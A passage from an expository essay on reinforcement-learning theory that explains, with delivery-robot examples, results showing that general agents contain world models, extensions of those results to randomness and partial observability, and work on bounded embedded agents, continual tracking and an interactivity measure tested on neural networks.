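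At depth 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could give one, because an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its first action can be optimal without any information about the probabilities. For example, suppose a robot can push a door with its left or right arm, and both are equally likely to open it. Either choice is optimal whether the door opens 1% of the time or 99%, so we can't infer that probability from the robot's choice.

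They also tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on varying amounts of experience and measured the greatest depth at which each still did well on average. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as one over the square root of the depth. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover these probabilities, though the environment was very small.

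### A model of what, exactly?

The theorem threatens Brooks's proposal less than it appears to. In its setting, the agent sees the complete state at every step, so it never has to remember where anything is, but it must have information about what its actions would lead to. An agent could therefore sense the present instead of storing a record of it, and still need a model to predict the future. Kirsh drew a similar distinction.

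The theorem also doesn't show that an agent models parts of the world that are irrelevant to its goals. Richens and colleagues need only about $n$ goals to recover one transition probability, but all of these goals depend on that transition. They can recover the whole model because they assume the agent is competent at goals about every part of its environment. The delivery robot is competent only at deliveries, so the theorem implies nothing about what it knows about the 90 doors that are on neither route. The theorem also doesn't apply to Herbert, which only collected cans.

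Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". This is right if "general" means competent at all such goals, but a designer still doesn't have to build in an explicit model, because training without one may produce the same information inside the agent's policy. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, since a policy can contain a model merely in the sense that an outsider could reconstruct it by querying the policy enough times.

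An agent that can pursue new goals may also know less about causes than one that can cope with a changed environment. Suppose the locks on two doors always change together. The robot can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each combination is after each of its actions, even if it doesn't know which lock controls the other. It would need to know which one does if a technician disconnected one of them. Richens and colleagues draw this distinction by comparing their theorem with an earlier one, which shows that agents that can adapt to enough changes in their environment must have learned a causal model.

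If general competence requires an accurate model, as the theorem implies, then an agent too small to hold that model can't be generally competent. Suppose the delivery robot could use its four bits to learn how often doors open. The 16 settings could record one door's probability to within about 0.03, but that would leave no bits for a second door. The robot could be fairly good at every goal about one door, or at a few goals about several.

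### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often choose partly at random and see only part of the world. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases. For an agent that may choose at random, the researcher offers the same alternatives and finds the number at which the agent stops favouring one and starts favouring the other. If the goals involve $m$ trials, such as pushes of a door, the error is at most

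$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For 100 pushes of the sticking door and a failure rate of 0.1, this is 0.078, compared with 0.052 for an agent that never chooses at random.

The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always have at least half the best chance of success, and its choices would contain no information about the door. An agent can therefore use randomness to avoid learning only if that level of performance is enough.

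More surprisingly, the result extends to partial observation, even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the true states, and the agent can achieve them without knowing that it has. The goals also have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the sticking door and push it as many times as the goal requires. Its only real decision is the first one, between "at most $r$ openings" and "more than $r$", which requires the door's true probability.

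The result therefore describes what a blind agent would have to know to succeed, not how it could find out. An agent that could never tell whether the door had opened could not learn the probability from experience. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and might fail if delays counted against the agent. Both conditions are normal for real agents, so we can conclude little about them from this part of the extension.

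Another result in the same paper is more practical because it needs only goals with two simple alternatives. Offered two openings in a row (a chance of 0.36) or one failure to open (0.4), the best robot chooses the failure, which shows that the door's probability of opening is at most 0.62. Offered three openings in a row (0.216) or two failures (0.16), it chooses the openings, so the probability is at least 0.57. With longer runs, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than the original bound. An agent's choices can therefore reveal a model even if the agent can't handle very complicated goals.

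### Tracking a changing situation

All these theorems about transition probabilities assume that they stay fixed. But the probabilities may seem to change for a small agent, because it can't represent what they depend on. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent will have to keep learning as it acts if it can't feasibly learn a complete model.

Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) is that for many problems the world will always be much larger than any agent learning about it. Such an agent may have no room for the best fixed solution. It may then do better to continually adjust a rough solution to suit its present situation, which is called tracking, than to settle on a single solution.

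Suppose the delivery robot moves to a different building every 30 days and works in 100 buildings. In each building, one of two routes is always clear and the other is always blocked, and each route is equally likely to be the clear one. A complete model needs 100 bits, one per building, and some way to recognise the buildings. If a robot with one bit of memory always takes the same route, it will deliver on about half of all days. But if it uses the bit to record which route is working now, and changes it after each failure, it fails only on the first day in about half of the buildings, so it delivers on 98% of days.

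The buildings in this example never change. The robot has to keep learning only because it can't remember them all. Tracking works because the robot stays in each building long enough to benefit from what it learns there. If it moved every two days, it would deliver 75% of the time, and if it moved every day, it would do no better than with a fixed route.

Tracking has the same weakness as Brooks's approach, because the robot discovers that its model is out of date by failing. Losing about one delivery every two months does little harm, but an agent can't learn this way about mistakes it wouldn't survive.

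### An agent made of cells

Researchers who study continual learning often make the world artificially big for an agent by limiting its memory or computing power. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) argues that such limits can be arbitrary and can stop researchers from benefiting from larger agents. It instead derives the limit from the agent being part of its environment.

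Their environments are universal, meaning they can run any computer program, and local, meaning each small part changes by the same rule, based only on what is near it. Conway's Game of Life is an example. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. With a suitable starting pattern, it can carry out any computation.

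An embedded agent is then a finite group of cells. Some receive input, some produce output, and the rest hold the agent's internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if outside events can affect the internal cells only through the input cells, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent with a memory, acting in a world it sees only in part. The dualistic picture can therefore accurately describe an embedded agent, as long as nothing bypasses the input cells, as a flat battery would.

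They also prove that the size of an agent's internal state space limits its capacity. This is the storage argument applied to behaviour. For example, a robot with four bits of memory and unchanging input can't flash a light on exactly every 17th step, because it has only 16 internal states and must start repeating itself within 16 steps. A larger agent could do this, but the grid is infinite, so every agent has some behaviour it can't produce.

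### Complex but predictable

A bounded agent doesn't automatically need to keep learning. If its task is easy, it can learn the answer and stop. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore propose a goal for which stopping is always a mistake, and call it interactivity. Let $b$ be the agent's behaviour, meaning its inputs and outputs, and let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $x$. The interactivity of the next $T$ steps is

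$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1}).$$

The first term is the complexity of the agent's future behaviour taken by itself. The second is its complexity for someone who already knows the agent's past. The difference is large when the future is complex but the past makes it predictable. Three robots show how this works over 1,000 steps, at each of which the robot turns left or right:

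| Behaviour over the next 1,000 steps | Bits to describe it | Bits, given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left | A few | A few | About 0 |
| Tosses a coin at every step | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 0 |
| Repeats 1,000 coin-toss turns it made before | About 1,000 | A few | About 1,000 |

Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that interactivity measures an agent's capability for continually adaptive behaviour, though they call this thesis speculative and philosophical. The third robot is a problem for the thesis, because a machine that repeated the same 1,000 turns forever would keep its high score without learning anything.

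The practical version of interactivity avoids this problem. No program can calculate $K$ in general, so this version replaces it with the errors of a predictor inside the agent, which learns to forecast the agent's own inputs and outputs. The predictor runs forward twice over the same behaviour, once frozen in its current state and once learning as it goes. Interactivity is the total squared error of the frozen predictor minus that of the learning one. If the predictor already predicts the 1,000 repeated turns perfectly, both errors are 0, and so is the robot's score. To keep its score above 0, an agent has to keep doing things that it can't yet predict but can learn to predict.

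For this version, Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent's finite capacity limits its score, and that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. The second result holds because a predictor that stops learning is the same as its frozen copy, so the difference is 0. If the policy stops changing instead, the predictor can eventually learn everything about the agent's behaviour, after which further learning doesn't help.

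The proof is sound, but its goal rewards learning directly, so the conclusion nearly follows from the choice of goal. It doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary goal must keep learning. A delivery robot in a single building with two permanently clear routes could stop learning after the first day and perform just as well. The case for tracking in pursuit of ordinary goals still depends on examples like the 100 buildings, where the agent keeps encountering situations it has no room to remember.

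### An agent that sees only itself

Lewandowski and colleagues tested whether neural networks can keep up this kind of learning by building an agent whose only input was its own previous action. It had no outside world, and its only goal was interactivity. A linear predictor forecast the agent's future actions, and a deep (multi-layer) network chose each next action. They trained this network to choose actions that the predictor would get wrong if it stopped learning but could learn to forecast if it continued.

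They compared deep linear networks with deep ReLU networks. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies and adds, so a single layer could replace them all. A deep ReLU network also sets negative numbers to zero between layers, which lets it represent far more complicated functions.

The ReLU network did worse than the linear network. Its interactivity collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable structure. The linear network sustained its interactivity, with actions that rose and fell in a wave whose pattern kept changing. A fixed linear predictor could follow any short stretch of the wave, but only a predictor that kept learning could follow all of it.

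Making the linear network wider helped slightly, but making it deeper helped a lot. Since extra layers don't let a linear network represent more complicated functions, the benefit must come from how the network learns. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that a larger network can change its linear function faster. For an agent that tracks its situation, how quickly it can replace its model may therefore matter more than how detailed a model it can represent.

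This is one artificial task, and the linear predictor may have favoured a linear policy. But the collapse fits earlier findings that deep nonlinear networks can gradually lose their ability to learn when training never ends, a problem known as loss of plasticity. If the collapse also occurs in agents with outside goals, a designer can't rely on an ordinary deep network to keep an agent's small model up to date.

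Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity has the capacity to learn any behaviour that requires no more interactivity than that, including behaviour that earns the most reward. The experiment doesn't test this. A delivery robot could score highly on interactivity by driving up and down a corridor in an ever-changing rhythm, without delivering any parcels.
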